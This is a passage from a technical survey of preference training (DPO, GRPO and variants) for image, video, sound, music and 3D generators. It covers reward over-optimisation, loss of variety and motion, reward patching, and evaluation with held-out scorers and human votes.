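| DiverseGRPO | 0.440 | 42.6 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| DRIFT | 0.469 | 44.0 | 0.17 | 0.91 |

Every trained model lost much of the original variety, including those whose training rewarded variety directly. Some of this loss is welcome because the original range includes failed images. None of these measures separates failed images from good alternatives, but a recall of 0.07 to 0.17 is low enough that training has probably removed many good images too.

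The measures can also give conflicting results. CADS, a sampling method that requires no training, raised the DreamSim distance to 0.687, above the untuned model's, but its recall was only 0.70. Its images differed more from one another but covered less of the original range.

### Patching the reward

If a reward misses a known fault, a developer can add a detector for it. Hong and colleagues used a vision-language model to estimate the probability that an image is free of artefacts, and automatically refined the model's instructions using about 200 labelled images. Adding this reward to HPS raised the larger Janus-Pro's realism from 0.47 to 0.66 but lowered its aesthetic rating from 0.65 to 0.58. This is a good trade if, as Hong and colleagues believe, the earlier aesthetic rating was higher because of oversaturated colour.

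A model can learn to exploit a detector used in its reward. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of their trained FLUX.2-dev and found two recurring faults: unrequested garbled text, and photographic realism where the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration. They built a detector for each fault and used both as vetoes. An image with a detected fault loses any positive preference reward, but a fault-free image earns nothing extra.

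The veto worked much better than adding the detectors' verdicts to the reward, with a win rate of 63.5% compared with 52.6%, as judged by Gemini. But the model trained without any detectors reached 64.2%. The detectors led to more wins for clean text and faithfulness to the prompt, but did not raise the overall win rate. Averaging the weights of the two models raised it to 66.0%.

### Penalties and reference models

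A KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference model, good or bad, so it can be used without listing specific faults to penalise. He et al. measured the drawbacks of this penalty and compared it with their own method, GARDO. All the trained models in this table were trained on GenEval for 2,000 steps.

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
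| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without its variety term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The ordinary penalty protected quality and variety but lowered the GenEval score by 14 points. The penalised run also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, though leaving it out made little difference in the run without a penalty. The penalty can also make it harder for a model to learn new skills. After training on prompts with one to nine objects, the model drew ten objects correctly 28% of the time without a penalty and 9% with a strong one, compared with 1% for the untuned model.

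GARDO applies the penalty only to images whose reward looks suspicious. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that the image outscores on the training reward, then subtracts the average share that it outscores on two other scorers, ImageReward and an aesthetic model. If the training reward is text accuracy, an image that outscores 95% of the batch on it but only 20% and 30% on the other scorers gets 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. About the top 10% of images by this measure receive the penalty.

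GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current policy whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a fixed number of steps. This keeps the penalty from halting progress, but removes any fixed limit on the total drift from the original model. Similar resets every 32 iterations ruined a generator in the earlier DPO experiments, so their timing probably matters.

GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval with far less damage than plain GRPO, and its success rate on ten objects was 38%. Some over-optimisation remained, since its HPSv3 score still ended below the untuned model's. GARDO uses two of the paper's five "unseen" quality scorers to choose which images to penalise, so HPSv3 is better evidence than those two. Variety rose above its original level in the GARDO paper, but in the PickScore experiment in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, GARDO lost about 40% of the Vendi score, a measure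 of variety.

Liu and colleagues object that the usual penalty is weakest in the early denoising steps, when noise is highest, although about two-thirds of the variety between images arises in the first third of the steps. With Flow-GRPO's settings, the penalty on a given change in velocity is proportional to (1 − t)/t, where t is the noise level, so it is 81 times as heavy at a noise level of 0.1 as at 0.9. DiverseGRPO therefore penalises the squared distance between the trained and reference models' predicted next images, without dividing by the noise variance, and does so only in the first four steps.

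The type of divergence seems to matter less. Chiang, Duan and colleagues (*Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training*, 2026) trained two token-based generators, LlamaGen and Janus, with reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average. They conclude that Jensen–Shannon best balances performance and diversity. But on GenEval prompts, Janus's HPS v2.1 scores ranged only from 0.2872 to 0.2881 across the three divergences, and HPS v2.1 was also the training reward.

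Reverse KL gave the largest perceptual distance between images in four of six comparisons, despite its reputation for reducing variety. Part of the theoretical argument for Jensen–Shannon is that it adds no constant to the advantage when the policy equals the reference model. But such a constant doesn't change the average gradient, because the gradient of the log-likelihood averages to zero over the policy's own samples.

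### Clipping and near-equal rewards

Clipping should limit how far one batch of images can move the policy. Wang and colleagues found that in Flow-GRPO it restrained only half of the updates. Write Δ for the difference between the old and new policies' predicted next images, h for the step length, g for the amount of randomness and z for the noise. The logarithm of the probability ratio ρ is then

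log ρ = −‖Δ‖² / (2g²h) − Δ·z / (g√h)

The first term is never positive, so it pulls the ratio below 1. In their measurements, no ratio reached the upper limit, where clipping would stop the policy from moving further towards a highly rated image. In the last step, many ratios fell below the lower limit, where clipping stops the policy from moving further away from a poorly rated image.

GRPO-Guard removes the first term and multiplies the rest by g√h, which leaves −Δ·z. It also evens out the gradients, reducing the variation in their size between steps from about twentyfold to 2.5-fold. In training for legible text, accuracy was 0.93, compared with 0.94 without the method, while the average of the held-out scorers rose from 0.88 to 0.99 of the untuned model's level. On GenEval, that average rose only from 0.84 to 0.89. The method adds almost no computation but needs a new clipping range.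 When developers generate new images before every update, clipping has no effect, so the method changes training only by evening out the gradients.

Another route is to give less weight to tiny differences in reward, which GRPO magnifies when it divides by the standard deviation. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, raise the difference from the group's average to a power instead:

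A = sign(R − mean of R) · | R − mean of R |^(1 + γ)

At γ = 1, an image that scores 0.015 above average gets 100 times the advantage of one that scores 0.0015 above average. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch then keeps the scale of the advantages steady. FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score fell to 0.54 with DanceGRPO, but was 0.67 with the new advantages. He et al. only dropped the division and gained much less, with HPSv3 rising from 6.73 to 6.91.

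### Rewarding variety

DiverseGRPO adds a bonus for unusual images. It sorts the images for a prompt into clusters by DreamSim distance and gives each image a bonus proportional to √(N/n), where N is the number of images and n is the size of the image's cluster. If 24 images fall into clusters of 20 and 4, the bonuses are 1.10 and 2.45 before weighting. At nearly equal PickScores, variety as measured by DreamSim was 19% higher than with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 14% higher on FLUX. However, the baseline had no KL penalty, which makes it easier to beat, and DreamSim was used both to compute the bonus and to measure variety.

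Rewarding variety on its own would encourage strange or broken images. GARDO avoids this by rewarding variety only in images whose advantage is already positive. It multiplies each such image's advantage by its distance from the nearest other image in the group.

DRIFT changes training in three ways. It generates twice as many images as it needs and keeps a closely related half, which leaves out extreme rewards. It adds noise to the prompt's numerical representation, mostly in the early steps. It also gives each image a capped bonus for differing from the rest of its group. Over a complete denoising path, this bonus adds up to a measure of how much the finished image differs from the others, so a policy that produces more varied images gets a higher total reward. This changes which policy is best, although Liu and colleagues present a proof that it does not, and is presumably why the method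 works. Generating the extra images makes each update slower.

### Whether offline training is safer

In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps generating new images, and when one gets an undeserved high score, the next update makes similar images more common. Offline DPO avoids this because it trains on fixed preference pairs and doesn't score new images. Its updates also shrink as the policy learns to tell preferred images from rejected ones, which tends to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point.

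Preference labels reflect the tastes of the raters or scorers that produced them, so a bias towards saturated colours will carry over to the trained model. In theory, neither DPO nor KL-regularised reinforcement learning preserves variety better, because both have the same optimal policy for a given reward and β.

Offline training carries its own risk because nobody judges the new images the policy makes as it changes. The DPO loss can keep falling while the preferred images become less likely. In the FlowCPO experiments, offline DPO on general-preference pairs lowered the generator's GenEval score by 20 points, about twice as much as FLUX lost when DanceGRPO trained it on HPS alone. The generators, data and amounts of training differed, so the comparison does not show that DPO is worse, but the drop does show that training on fixed pairs can still lead to over-optimisation.

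A fair test would give both methods the same starting model and judge, save checkpoints throughout training, and compare checkpoints with equal reward or equal distance from the reference model. The comparisons on Janus-Pro and FUDOKI did not match checkpoints on either measure, so a method that looks safer there may only have stayed closer to the reference model. For now, a short offline run seems a reasonable low-risk choice, mainly because of its length.

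### Independent evaluation

A scorer used in training cannot show whether the images improved, because the policy may have exploited its errors. A held-out scorer can reveal some of this exploitation, but only if it doesn't share those errors. Scorers that rate one image at a time also cannot detect repetition across images. When Wang and colleagues trained on PickScore, the average across their three held-out scorers rose 16% above the untuned model's, but the faces were nearly identical across seeds and the bodies had distorted proportions.

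Large AI models are only partly independent judges. Ban and colleagues used Gemini models to write their checklists, select the best checkpoint and judge the results, so GPT-5.4's judgments are a useful check. For FLUX.2-dev trained on votes alone, the win rates from Gemini and GPT-5.4 differed by nine points. Judges that verify facts can also be biased, as the detector was in Bhatnagar's study of best-of-N sampling.

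Blind human votes can expose faults that no scorer measures, but small studies give imprecise results. In a study by Wang and colleagues, people compared 100 pairs of images and clearly preferred GRPO-Guard to the baseline for image quality. With 100 votes, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a study of this size can confirm a large difference but cannot rank two similar methods.

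Arenas collect many more votes, on prompts that users write themselves, and so provide the best evidence that a model has become more popular with those users. Ban and colleagues' FLUX.2-dev gained 69 rating points, far more than the margin of about 13 points on its final rating. But the first stage of training had already raised its rating to 1190, and the later stages added only 12 points, so these ratings don't establish that the later stages helped.

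Neither kind of vote measures variety if each voter sees one image per model. A model that draws the same attractive face every time could win most of its comparisons. To catch this, an evaluator has to generate several images per prompt and either measure how much they differ or show people the whole set.

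## Preference training for video

A video can fail even when every frame looks good on its own. A face may slowly turn into a different face, a dropped glass may drift upwards, or nothing may move at all. Small errors in single frames can also build up over a clip, as Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Video Generation Models*, a survey of post-training methods. Training goals can conflict, because steadier videos are often less expressive. Reliable labels for motion and consistency are scarce and expensive, so developers often rely on automatic judges, which have their own biases.

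Preference training uses nearly the same equations for video as for images. A video is a longer array of numbers, and the denoising error is averaged over all of its frames. DPO and GRPO therefore work on video in principle, but each sample takes far more computation, and one label has to cover everything that happens in the clip.

### What a group of samples costs

Published generation times allow a rough comparison between images and video. Bhatnagar measured 1.75 seconds per image for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on an A100 GPU. *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), which describes an open video generator from Meituan, gives times on a newer H800 for 93-frame clips, which last about six seconds at 15 frames per second.

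| Output | One sample | Group of 24 | Group of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1.75 seconds | 42 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Video, 480p | 341.5 seconds | 2.3 hours | 23 minutes |
| Video, 720p | 1,429.5 seconds | 9.5 hours | 95 minutes |

By these figures, a 24-sample group takes about 200 times as long for 480p video as for images, and about 800 times as long for 720p. Part of the gap is because LongCat-Video is a much larger model than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, although it also ran on the faster GPU.

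Training samples can be rougher than finished videos. LongCat-Video's reinforcement learning used 16 denoising steps instead of 50, which would cut the time to generate a 480p clip to about 109 seconds. A group of 24 clips would still take 44 minutes on one GPU.

### Offline training with automatic labels

Offline training limits this computation by generating the videos once. In *VideoDPO*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) generated four videos for each of 10,000 human-written prompts, using the model they were about to train. They ranked the four with an automatic score, OmniScore, and used the best and worst as a preference pair. OmniScore combines measures of image quality and beauty within frames, consistency and smoothness between frames, the amount of motion, and agreement with the prompt.

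VideoDPO gives more weight to pairs with unusual scores. If f(s) is the share of all the videos whose score falls in the same narrow band as s, the weight of a pair is

weight = ( b / √( f(s_w) · f(s_l) ) )^a

Most videos score near the middle, so a pair with a very good winner and a very bad loser gets a large weight. With a = 0.72, a pair whose scores each fall in a band containing 1% of the videos gets 2.7 times the weight of a pair whose scores each fall in a band containing 4%.

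VideoDPO raised the total score of VideoCrafter2, an open generator, from 80.44 to 81.93 on VBench, a benchmark that covers 16 aspects of video quality. Fine-tuning on only the preferred video from each pair lowered the score to 78.78. The gains on two other generators were smaller, 0.85 and 0.50 points. OmniScore, the reward used to label the pairs, follows VBench's design, so evaluating on VBench is close to testing the model on its training reward. VideoCrafter2's PickScore, which was not used for labeling, stayed at 20.65.

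Liu and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the weights, since plain DPO reached only 80.89. This attribution is less certain because the run without weights has the same VBench scores in every column as a run with only two videos per prompt. Another pair of supposedly different runs also has identical scores, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

### VideoReward and Flow-DPO

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected human labels on a much larger scale. They wrote and gathered 16,000 prompts, generated 108,000 videos with 12 different models, and paired them into 182,000 comparisons. Professional annotators judged each pair separately on visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the prompt, and could declare a tie on any of the three. They also rated every video from 1 to 5.

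The same people provided both pairwise preferences and individual scores, which allows a cleaner comparison than the one behind Qwen-Image-2.0's choice of scores. At every dataset size, a reward model trained on the pairs predicted held-out preferences better than one trained on the scores. Annotators could often see a difference between two videos they had given the same score. However, the test slightly favours training on pairs because it also involves predicting the winner of a pair.

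The final reward model, VideoReward, learns from ties as well, through an extension of the Bradley–Terry model:

P( A beats B ) = exp(r_A) / ( exp(r_A) + θ · exp(r_B) )

With θ = 5, two videos with equal scores tie two-thirds of the time, and each wins one-sixth of the time. A score gap of 3 gives the better video an 80% chance of winning. Without this change, the model often gave clearly different scores to videos that people considered equal.

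Video reward models can go out of date quickly. VideoScore picked the preferred clip 72% of the time on short videos from older generators, but only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on videos from newer ones. VideoReward, a later model, picked the preferred clip 74% of the time on the newer videos.

Liu and colleagues then used VideoReward to relabel their pairs and compared several ways of training a flow-matching video generator on them. Flow-DPO is the Diffusion-DPO loss with velocity errors. A direct derivation multiplies those errors by

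β_t = β · (1 − t)²

which is 0.81β at a noise level of 0.1 but only 0.01β at 0.9. They also tried a constant β. Supervised fine-tuning used only the winners, and reward-weighted regression (RWR) imitated every video in proportion to the exponential of its reward. The table shows win rates against the untuned model on one set of prompts, with VideoReward as the judge.

| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Agreement with text | VBench total |
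|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.19 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.3% | 76.1% | 46.4% | 82.31 |
| Flow-RWR | 59.1% | 69.7% | 48.4% | 82.27 |
| Flow-DPO, β_t varies | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% | 80.90 |
| Flow-DPO, constant β | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% | 83.41 |

Constant-β Flow-DPO was the only method that improved all three qualities and the VBench total. The version with varying β won more often on motion but followed prompts much less well, and its videos had visible artefacts. Liu and colleagues attribute these problems to a weak constraint to the reference model at high noise levels, which let the policy exploit the reward. A developer who copies the formula used for images without checking β could therefore conclude that DPO does not suit video.

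VideoReward both labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so the win rates are a fair comparison of the losses but probably overstate the improvement people would see. In a human study, people preferred the constant-β model to the untuned one. However, long training with Flow-DPO badly damaged the videos, and the researchers had to train only small added matrices to prevent this.

The three qualities also trade off against one another. In a separate experiment, the same team left the generator unchanged and used the reward's gradient to steer sampling. With visual and motion quality weighted equally and text agreement given no weight, the steered videos won 86% of comparisons on visual quality and 93% on motion quality, but only 27% on text agreement.

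### OnlineVPO: fresh pairs for video

*OnlineVPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied online DPO to video, with VideoScore as the judge. The current policy replaced the reference model every 200 updates. Replacing the reference model more or less often gave worse results.

A video judge was chosen because image scorers are poor at picking videos. For each of about 100 prompts, trained annotators chose the best of eight clips. VideoScore ranked the annotators' choice first 41% of the time, and HPS v2 25% of the time. ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer did little or no better than the 12.5% expected by chance.

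OnlineVPO raised the VBench subject consistency of Open-Sora 1.2, a small open generator, from 95.4 to 97.6 and its image quality from 62.4 to 67.4. The comparison between training on fresh pairs and training on stored pairs is more informative, because VideoScore labelled both. Fresh pairs gave a higher aesthetic score (55.4 against 53.3) and much more motion. The study includes only one run of each kind, but it separates the effect of fresh data from the effect of a new judge more cleanly than most of the image experiments do.

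DPO also needs less memory than reward feedback learning (ReFL), an older approach that passes the reward's gradient back through the decoded video into the generator. On an A100, ReFL could handle at most 68 frames at 240p or 17 frames at 360p. The DPO loss needs no gradient from the judge, and training on 68 frames at 720p still left a quarter of the memory free.

### Reinforcement learning on large video models

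In DanceGRPO, Xue and colleagues ran an early test of GRPO on large video generators. For text-to-video, they trained HunyuanVideo, an open model from Tencent, on clips of 480 by 480 pixels. They rejected VideoScore because its rewards were unstable and instead used VideoReward, which they call VideoAlign. OnlineVPO had succeeded with VideoScore on a weaker generator, whose clips were probably more like VideoScore's training data. OnlineVPO also used DPO, which needs only the order of the scores and so tolerates an erratic scale better than GRPO does.

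The visual quality score rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and the motion quality score from 1.37 to 3.85. The paper presents these as gains of 56% and 181%, but percentages mean little on a scale without a natural zero, and the model that produced the scores also supplied the training reward. Artists who compared videos for 200 prompts preferred the trained model's, which is better evidence. Xue and colleagues dropped the reward for agreement with the text because it was unstable, which is a risk given how far text agreement fell in the steering experiment.

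They also trained SkyReels-I2V, which animates a given image. Because the image already fixes most of the appearance and content, they rewarded only motion quality, and the motion-quality score rose by 91%.

LongCat-Video's developers used GRPO as the main preference stage after supervised fine-tuning. Each update used 64 prompts with only four videos each, and training lasted 500 updates, or 128,000 videos in all. They made several changes to learn more from each small group:

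- All four videos start from the same noise, and only one denoising step, chosen from the early ones, is random. Any difference in reward then comes from that step.
- The advantage divides by the largest standard deviation among all the groups in the batch, so four nearly equal videos no longer produce large updates.
- The loss is rescaled to even out the gradients across noise levels.

The last change matters more for video than for images. For a step of length h at noise level t, the ordinary gradient is proportional to √( h · (1 − t) / t ). Video generators take many short steps at high noise levels, where this factor is small. With h = 0.02, the factor is 0.14 at t = 0.5 and 0.05 at t = 0.9. LongCat-Video divides the loss by this factor and corrects the KL penalty in a similar way.

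The rewards cover visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the text. The team trained only on text-to-video and reports that the gains carried over to animating images and continuing videos. In human ratings of text-to-video quality, the finished model nearly tied with PixVerse-V5, a commercial generator, with 242 wins and 246 losses. For animating images, raters scored its motion lowest of the four models compared. These ratings reflect the whole training process, so they do not show how much GRPO contributed.

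### Earning reward by moving less

The characteristic failure of preference training for video is that the model learns to generate less motion. Most visible faults, such as warped limbs, blur and changing faces, appear when something moves, so a nearly still clip avoids them and scores well for smoothness, consistency and frame quality. Human labels can have the same effect if people reject broken motion more often than they reject dull videos.

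VBench tracks this with its dynamic degree, the percentage of videos that contain substantial motion.

| Training | Generator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoDPO | VideoCrafter2 | 42.5 | 32.6 |
| VideoDPO | T2V-Turbo | 27.8 | 29.9 |
| VideoDPO | CogVideo | 31.3 | 38.9 |
| DPO on stored pairs, VideoScore | Open-Sora 1.2 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| OnlineVPO, rewarding consistency | Open-Sora 1.2 | 44.0 | 43.0 |
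| OnlineVPO, rewarding motion | Open-Sora 1.2 | 44.0 | 57.0 |
| OnlineVPO | CogVideoX-2B | 55.6 | 39.4 |

Preference training often reduces motion in generated videos, but not always. VideoDPO used the same score on three generators. Motion fell on one of them, even though the score includes the amount of motion, but not on the other two. Fresh pairs sampled online nearly preserved motion on Open-Sora but not on CogVideoX-2B, so online sampling does not reliably prevent the loss either.

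Zhang and colleagues reply that more motion does not make a video better, and a shaking camera would indeed raise the dynamic degree. But a drop in that score from 56 to 39 is hard to dismiss, since people who ask for a running horse presumably want it to run.

Rewarding motion directly can make other aspects of a video worse. When OnlineVPO rewarded only the amount of motion, subject consistency fell from 95.4 to 92.1 and the aesthetic score from 52.7 to 49.0. Averaging all of VideoScore's dimensions gave a dynamic degree of 55 and an aesthetic score of 51.3, with consistency unchanged. Zhang and colleagues considered this result mediocre and preferred to reward consistency alone, but averaging looks like the better choice for a user who cares about movement.

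Rewarding motion quality may not make videos more dynamic, because smooth, plausible motion can also be very slight. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) reports GRPO experiments on Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter open generator from Alibaba. Training with VideoReward lowered the dynamic degree, although motion quality is one of the three dimensions VideoReward scores. For a prompt about two fighters, the untuned model's video was already almost static, and training often reduced the action further. The paper's own reward model, UnifiedReward-Flex, adapts its criteria to each prompt, so the criteria can call for vigorous movement in a fight and little in a portrait. Training with it raised the dynamic degree from 58.6 to 70.8.

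LongCat-Video's output also lost motion when HPSv3, which scores frames as separate images, was the only reward. LongCat-Video therefore adds a motion reward model based on VideoReward and fine-tuned on in-house labels. This model takes only greyscale video as input, because the colour version favoured certain colours. Training with both rewards kept the videos moving while HPSv3 still improved their appearance.

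### One label for many frames

All of these methods give each clip a single label or total reward, even when a fault lasts half a second. If a hand breaks apart in 9 of a losing clip's 93 frames, DPO raises the denoising error on all 93, including the 84 good ones. It also reinforces any brief fault in the winning clip.

Scoring individual frames gives more detail, but what the policy learns depends on how the scores are combined. LongCat-Video's visual reward averages HPSv3 scores over all frames. If 10% of the frames are broken and score 2 while the rest score 8, the clip still gets 7.4. Its second HPSv3 reward, which compares frames with the caption, uses only the best 30% of frames. This avoids penalising a video because its caption describes something that appears only briefly, but a short fault would have no effect on the score.

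Judges also skip frames to save computation. VideoReward normally samples two frames per second, so it can easily miss a flicker between them. Xue and colleagues increased this rate, which made training more stable.

The denoising error is already a sum over parts of the video, so a developer could easily write a loss that compares winner and loser only on the seconds that an annotator marked. Such labels would work better for a broken hand than for a face that changes gradually, because each segment of the face clip may look fine on its own. Modern generators also compress several frames together, which, as Li and colleagues note, makes fine details of timing harder to target. Segment labels would therefore have to supplement labels for whole clips.

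### Whether the cost favours offline training

Offline training still requires substantial sampling when developers generate their own pairs. At LongCat-Video's 480p speed, generating 40,000 videos, as many as VideoDPO used, would take about 3,800 GPU-hours at 50 steps each. Sampling all 128,000 videos for LongCat-Video's online run would take about 3,900 GPU-hours at 16 steps each if every clip were 480p, but some were 720p, which takes about four times as long. The offline videos need more steps because the preferred video in each stored pair should be good enough to imitate.

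The saving is much larger when developers reuse existing videos or need human judges, who are too slow for a continuous online loop. But stored videos become outdated. The labels used to train the VideoReward reward model have stayed useful longer in that form than they probably would have as training pairs, since both DanceGRPO and LongCat-Video built on that model.

Semi-online training seems better suited to video than to images because it avoids waits between updates, which would last minutes with video. It does not reduce the number of videos. The evidence that a short lag does little harm comes mostly from language models. The Open-Sora experiment shows only that never refreshing the pairs substantially reduced motion.

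Published practice has moved towards online training without abandoning DPO. In May 2025, Xue and colleagues wrote that production models relied mostly on DPO and ReFL. The Step-Video-T2V team had used DPO with human ratings. By October, LongCat-Video's developers had chosen GRPO and limited the compute by using small groups, fewer denoising steps and a short run. Later methods try to reduce the compute further. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Euphonium, which steers each denoising step with a reward gradient, made video training converge 1.66 times as fast. This saving is useful but small compared with a 200-fold difference in compute per group.

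## Preference training for sound, 3D, image editing and multi-purpose models

The Diffusion-DPO loss needs only a denoising error for each of two outputs, so in principle it works for any generator that learns by removing noise, whether it makes pictures, music or 3D shapes. The judges that compare outputs are harder to reuse. PickScore cannot rate a sound, and a score for a single picture does not show whether an edit left the rest of a photograph unchanged. Developers extending preference training to a new kind of output therefore put much of their effort into finding judges and building preference pairs.

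### Sound effects

In *Tango 2*, Majumder, Hsu and colleagues (2024) applied Diffusion-DPO to Tango, a diffusion model that generates short recordings from text descriptions. They used CLAP rather than human annotators to label the 15,025 training pairs. CLAP is a network that measures how well a sound matches a text, as CLIP does for images.

The team built the pairs in two ways. In the first, Tango generated four clips from one description, and the clip with the highest CLAP score became the winner in a pair with each of the other three. In the second, which reused many of the same descriptions, GPT-4 altered the description, for example by changing race cars to bicycles or swapping the order of two events. Tango generated one clip from each version, and the clip from the altered description became the loser. This gives the loser a deliberate fault, which ordinary samples may lack. The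 team then scored the pairs with two versions of CLAP and removed those whose scores were too close or too far apart.

Training took about 3.5 hours on two A100 GPUs. People's ratings rose from 3.77 to 4.07 out of 5 for relevance to the description and from 3.81 to 3.99 for sound quality. At least four people rated each clip, but the test covered only 50 descriptions.

The altered descriptions seem to have helped. Without them, the CLAP score stayed at 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the full method, although removing them also cut the number of pairs by more than half. They did little to correct the order of events, where the error rate fell only from 88.2% to 87% even though almost a third of the pairs targeted timing. The method also used CLAP to filter those pairs, and a network that compares a whole clip with a whole sentence may easily miss the order.

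Majumder and colleagues argue that descriptions with several sounds benefited most, citing a gap in CLAP scores that widened as the number of sounds grew. But in their human ratings, relevance rose more for descriptions with one sound (0.61) than for those with several (0.27).

### Music

A clip can match its description and still have a muffled recording or an unsteady beat. Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MR-FlowDPO*, therefore used three automatic judges for music. CLAP measured the match with the text, and a second model predicted production quality on a scale from 1 to 10. The third judge was HuBERT, a network that learns recurring patterns in audio, which the team retrained on music:

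consistency = average over time of [ max over patterns c of log p(c | music, time) ]

The score is high when the music clearly fits a learned pattern at every moment. Silence and noise also scored highly, so the team had to set an upper limit.

The generator made 16 clips for each of 20,000 descriptions. In each pair, the winner had to beat the loser on all three measures, with a gap in the top 5% on one measure and above the median on the other two. The resulting 90,000 pairs were used to train two flow-matching generators with the usual DPO loss on velocity errors.

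Training with CLAP as the only judge improved the match with the text but made the tempo less steady. The tempo's standard deviation within a clip rose from 7.77 to 8.40 beats per minute. Training with all three judges lowered it to 6.00 and kept most of the improvement in text match.

In a listening test with 100 pairs of clips and five ratings per pair, the smaller generator, after training, won more often than it lost against its untuned version, by 25 percentage points (±12). The larger generator, MelodyFlow, led its untuned version by 17 points overall and 43 for audio quality, with no clear change in how well the music matched the text.

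Part of the improvement came from prompting. Ziv and colleagues also wrote the winner's three scores into the prompt during training and asked for very high scores when generating. A model pretrained with such prompts, but without DPO, reached a production quality of 8.25, compared with 7.08 for the plain model and 8.10 for the model with both. DPO's contribution is clearer for tempo, where the standard deviation was 8.67 with the prompts alone and 7.57 with both. The listeners compared only the full method with the plain model, so their votes do not separate the two effects.

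The training also moved the music further from real recordings. Fréchet Audio Distance, which measures this difference, rose from 2.70 to 6.47 for the smaller generator and from 4.96 to 11.26 for MelodyFlow. Listeners preferred the results, so a larger distance does not necessarily mean worse music. The increase could still reflect a loss of variety, which pairwise votes do not measure.

Fine-tuning on the winning clips alone slightly lowered production quality, much as fine-tuning on weak images lowered the quality of strong image generators. By contrast, *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026), which describes a small generator built for a competition, reports that repeated fine-tuning on the top tenth of samples brought most of the gain, while a short preference-tuning pass brought a gain no larger than noise. That pass came after the fine-tuning and aimed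 only at a better match with the text, so it had less to improve. The stricter selection of samples may also explain why fine-tuning worked better there.

The best-known collection of human judgements of music is private. According to *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), MusicRL used reinforcement learning on this large set of users' pairwise choices. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead trained TuneJury, an open music judge, on public votes, crowdsourced comparisons and expert ratings. Selecting samples with TuneJury and fine-tuning on the samples it scored highest both raised TuneJury scores, but this is weak evidence that listeners would notice an improvement. The competition entry used TuneJury as its reward.

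Speech allows a more objective check, because a speech recogniser can transcribe the output for comparison with the script. The transcript does not capture tone or naturalness, so this check can supplement human preferences but not replace them.

### DPO and GRPO on an equaliser

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with GRPO for training a language model to set a loudspeaker's equaliser. The model doesn't generate sound itself, but reads requests such as "make it warmer" and writes two numbers between −6 and 6 as the equaliser settings.

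The reward came from about 90,000 user responses, without a reward model:

reward ∝ density of accepted settings / density of all settings offered

If 10% of offered settings and 20% of accepted settings lie near some point, users accepted settings there at twice the average rate. Dividing the accepted share by the offered share corrects for earlier systems having offered some settings much more often than others.

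The table shows how often each trained model wrote two valid numbers on a group of requests that it had not seen in training.

| KL strength β | DPO, 0.5 billion parameters | DPO, 1.5 billion | GRPO, 0.5 billion | GRPO, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 10% | 94% | 100% |

GRPO was far more reliable than DPO. It gave invalid answers the lowest reward, so it penalised each new kind of mistake as soon as it appeared, whereas DPO's fixed pairs cover only the mistakes in the dataset. On a scale where 1 is the users' favourite setting, GRPO scored up to 0.53 and DPO at most 0.33. The row for β = 0 is not a fair test, though, because DPO multiplies its whole margin by β, so at zero the loss is constant and the model learns nothing.

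Running DPO after GRPO raised the larger model's score from 0.52 to 0.60 in the best configuration, but lowered it in three of the five tested. In a blind test, 11 listeners rated the model from that best configuration 3.04 out of 5 and a carefully prompted GPT-4o mini 2.92, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results have little bearing on sound or image generators, because a diffusion model always returns an array of the right size and so cannot fail by producing an invalid answer. The closest parallel to that failure is that offline DPO can move probability to images that nobody judged.

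### 3D objects

A preference pair for 3D consists of two objects made for the same prompt and rendered from the same camera positions. Scoring each rendered view with an image scorer and averaging the results misses the most characteristic fault, which is inconsistency between views.

Suppose the prompt asks for a person's head. A correct head might score 8 from the front, 7 from each side and 4 from the back, where only hair is visible. A faulty head with a face on all four sides could score 8 from every direction. Training on the average score would favour the faulty head, which averages 8 against 6.5 for the correct one. Using the lowest score instead would not help, because every view of the faulty head looks fine on its own.

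The judge therefore has to evaluate several views together or check the geometry. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes two methods for related problems that suggest how. PaCo-RL trains a reward model on pairs of images to keep a character consistent across scenes, and a reward for video reconstructs the camera's path in 3D and compares it with the requested path. Neither method would need a new loss. The survey also reports that Flow-GRPO made the output of HY-Motion 1.0, a billion-parameter generator of 3D human motion, more natural and more faithful to the text.

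### Inpainting and image editing

Inpainting fills a masked region of an image. Each preference pair contains two fills of the same region. Because the mask shows which pixels may change, the comparison mainly depends on whether the new content looks good and fits its surroundings.

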